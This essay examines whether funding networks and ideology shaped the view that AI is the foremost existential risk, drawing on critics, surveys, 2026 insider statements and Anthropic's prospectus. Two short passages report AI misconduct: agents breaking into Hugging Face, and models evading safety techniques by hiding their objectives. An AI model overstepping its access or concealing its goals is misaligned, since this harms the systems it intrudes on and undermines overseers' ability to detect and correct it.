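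Carla Cremer, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of CSER made the best-known criticism from within the field in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism, longtermism and a totalist ethics, and they thought few people outside the field accept all three. They believed that a small, unrepresentative group had decided which dangers mattered to everybody, and that its dependence on a few rich donors made that choice hard to challenge. They wanted more varied funding and ideas, and more democratic control.

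Cremer wrote afterwards that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish, partly because people feared that donors would stop supporting the two and their institutions. Such fear can silence people even if no donor would have punished them.

Donors can also change a field's opinion without frightening anyone. Suppose that 100 young researchers study global risks and 30 of them put AI first. If 90% of those 30 find a paid post but only 10% of the other 70 do, the field will end up with 27 specialists who put AI first and 7 who do not. The share who put AI first will have risen from 30% to nearly 80%, although nobody has changed their mind.

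Donors to vaccine research also prefer scientists who think vaccines work, but a vaccine that does not work will fail in a trial, and its supporters will have to notice. Donors who overrate the danger from AI may not find out for decades.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community forms and passes on its beliefs. They analysed its career advice and online forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. At each stage she learns what to worry about from people who learnt it in the same way.

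Ahmed told Hendrix that outsiders also came for the money. Some computer science professors used grants from the FTX Future Fund to take a term off teaching and did not look into the ideas behind them. Other people said they did not agree with all of effective altruism but liked the community. People who join for money or companionship may later adopt the community's opinions without weighing them.

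The study explains how the belief spreads, but it cannot show that the belief is wrong, or even that this community is unusual. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study other groups in depth, and economists also have forums, prizes and favourite books. Evidence that criticism has less effect in AI safety than in a comparable field would strengthen the study's case.

Much of the work on AI risk has bypassed universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual community, researchers who feared AI avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Researchers can get responses to a new idea on a forum within hours, whereas a journal may take a year. But most of the forum's readers share the author's assumptions, while a journal can send a paper to a reviewer who thinks the whole subject is a mistake.

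### The ideologies behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to building AGI at all. They trace the goal to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres was part of this community for ten years and worked on AI safety. Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the movements grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and that many of the same racist and ableist attitudes survive in them. They say that members build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

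Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains half or less of the AI industry. In Torres's account, DeepMind's founders started the company because they believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction, and Google later bought the company because it saw a chance to profit. Torres thinks that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

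The movements may explain who started the AGI companies, and when, given how DeepMind and OpenAI began. They are a less plausible explanation for why anybody wants AGI. The scientists who founded AI research in 1956 hoped to make machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, decades before effective altruism existed.

The charge of eugenics is relevant to what people stand to lose, but it does not affect whether a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Someone who finds Bostrom's future of computer minds in other star systems repellent will not count its absence as a loss, and so will see less difference between extinction and other disasters.

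Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue in which their paper appeared, gave the example of a program that only diagnoses disease, which people can understand and control much more easily than a machine meant to solve any problem. MIRI would agree. Someone could accept everything Gebru and Torres write about the ideologies and still support a ban on superintelligence.

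### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) argues that effective altruism is driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems. According to Time, Gebru's institute studies the industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries. Some label disturbing material so that AI systems can learn from it. Gebru objects that imaginary future victims receive attention that these workers need now. The journal Nature published an editorial with a similar argument in June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

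Huw Price responded in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) with a version of his seat-belt argument, that a bad enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The argument does not show that people can discuss one kind of harm without neglecting the other.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with survey experiments in which people saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which remained their greater concern. The experiments had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. In the post, she calls the existential fear "sci-fi doom",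 so she presumably did not want to defend it.

The result counters the charge about public opinion, but Gebru's and Metcalf's complaint is mainly about money and influence. Readers can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and congressional offices can take only a limited number of fellows. Whether work on present harms loses funding depends on what the donors would otherwise have done. Moskovitz and Tuna might well have given more to malaria nets or pandemic prevention, and nothing extra to data workers. Competition for legislators' time is a more serious problem, because a hearing on extinction takes up time that the committee could have used to discuss wages.

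### Who gains from talk of powerful AI?

In an essay for Undark, a critic asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why people who profit from AI lead the warnings about it. One answer was that warning of a hypothetical threat is easier for them than dealing with the harm their products already do. Saying that AI might end the world also makes it sound valuable, and strict safety rules may be harder on small competitors than on large companies.

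Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Dario Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to help Anthropic's business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Amodei replied that his concerns are genuine, and that people can verify some of his claims now while others depend on what happens in the future. The claim about extinction can't be verified yet.

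Some donors also have a financial interest, since Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments in Anthropic gain value if people believe AI will become powerful. AI safety groups that expect to receive some of the shares Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity have a reason to want the share price to rise, even though part of their job is to criticise the company.

These interests give people a reason to claim that AI will be powerful, but not that everybody should stop building it, because a ban on superintelligence would destroy much of the shares' value. The conflict of interest therefore explains support for safety research better than it explains MIRI's campaign for a halt. It may even lead people close to the companies to play down the danger. It also cannot explain where the argument came from, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom made it long before there was an AGI company worth investing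 in.

### What the companies and their staff said in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

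The signatories had seen systems that outsiders had not, and many probably owned shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But they asked only for the ability to slow down, which required little sacrifice. They were also a minority. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, roughly four times the number of signatures from all the companies together. Some signatories had presumably chosen their careers because they already feared AI, so their support is not independent of the network.

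Even a company that wants to slow down may not do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but if only one does, it loses ground and the danger remains. Public support for an industry-wide slowdown is therefore hard to interpret, because a company worried about the danger and one that only wants to avoid falling behind would both express it. In November, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and said it would be better to give up superintelligence than to lose control of the future, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI also argued that common thresholds would protect cautious companies from losing business.

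Costly actions are better evidence. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, and it ruled out going public in 2026 while Sam Altman spoke of safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A company may delay a share sale for several reasons, but pausing training is expensive, so a company is unlikely to do it just for publicity. An Anthropic researcher also quit his job in September and warned that the companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

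Anthropic's share prospectus followed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

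The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus fills 93 of 335 pages, but its length proves little. Much of it covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff, and the finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Companies have a legal reason to be thorough, because investors may sue over a danger that the prospectus left out. The warning therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's directors expect a disaster.

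Anthropic's prospectus is still awkward for anyone who thinks the fear is only marketing. According to The State of AI, Anthropic for years had little to lose by talking about existential risk, and doing so helped set it apart from its competitors. In a prospectus, the same words can put off investors, and the company's officers are answerable for them. If the fear were only a sales pitch, the prospectus would be a natural place to tone it down. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic did tone it down. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound like a normal company.

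Despite its warning, Anthropic devoted only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety work during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This figure may understate the effort, since safety work may need clever people more than computers. But judged by its use of computing power, Anthropic does not appear to put extinction first. Neither the prospectus nor the employees' statement compares AI with pandemics or nuclear war, so they are evidence that insiders take the danger seriously, but not that it is the greatest one.

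### Who reached the view independently?

Some people feared intelligent machines before any of the institutes existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960 that the catastrophe of machines' dominance came nearer as they became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended their standard AI textbook by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. But Wiener and Good did not claim that machines were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and even Bostrom put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth on his list in 2002. The network is therefore much more responsible for the ranking than for the fear.

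The most important later converts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Neither needed the donors' money or approval. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He no longer thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had come to suspect that digital systems learn in a better way than brains, because thousands of copies of a model can study different things and immediately share everything they learn.

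Hinton had already met the argument by 2015, when The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom described the two men talking at a conference in London. Hinton was gloomy then about how governments would use AI, but he did not expect superintelligence before 2070. Over the next eight years he changed his mind because the technology improved faster than he expected, not because he heard a new argument from Oxford. That makes him a fairly independent witness on how soon the danger may come, which is one premise of the case for putting AI first. He also told Reuters that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change, though he did not want to play climate change down.

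Bengio is a less clear case than Hinton because he already had ties to the network. He has said that ChatGPT made him take the danger seriously in early 2023, but he had signed the Future of Life Institute's first open letter in 2015, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million for safety research at his institute in Montreal. He knew the network's ideas for years without sharing its alarm, so if the money changed his opinion, it did so slowly. LeCun, who won the same prize and has access to the same evidence, remains unconvinced.

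In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Bill Gates and many professors with no evident tie to the institutes. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement in a speech that September. The statement is the best evidence that the concern had spread well beyond the network, although the network helped to produce that evidence. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy. The signatories also placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them, so someone who ranked AI third could have signed.

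### What a ranking without the network would take

An independent ranking would need sponsors with no stake in the answer, such as several national science academies. They would recruit people who are good at judging evidence and had not chosen to work on any of the dangers. Specialists in each danger would explain their case to the whole group, and critics would reply. Everyone in the group would then separately estimate the chance of each danger causing a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction, and write down their figures before seeing anyone else's.

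Nobody has done a fully independent assessment of the ranking. The closest is the 2022 forecasting tournament, which Open Philanthropy helped to pay for. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If contact with the network makes people more worried about AI, that might explain part of the gap in concern between the two groups, although people who already feared AI were also more likely to go to the meetings.

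The superforecasters were thus mostly outsiders, and their sponsor presumably did not welcome their low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Yet they ranked AI first as a cause of extinction. This suggests that people with little connection to the network may be far less alarmed than its members but still rank the dangers in the same order.
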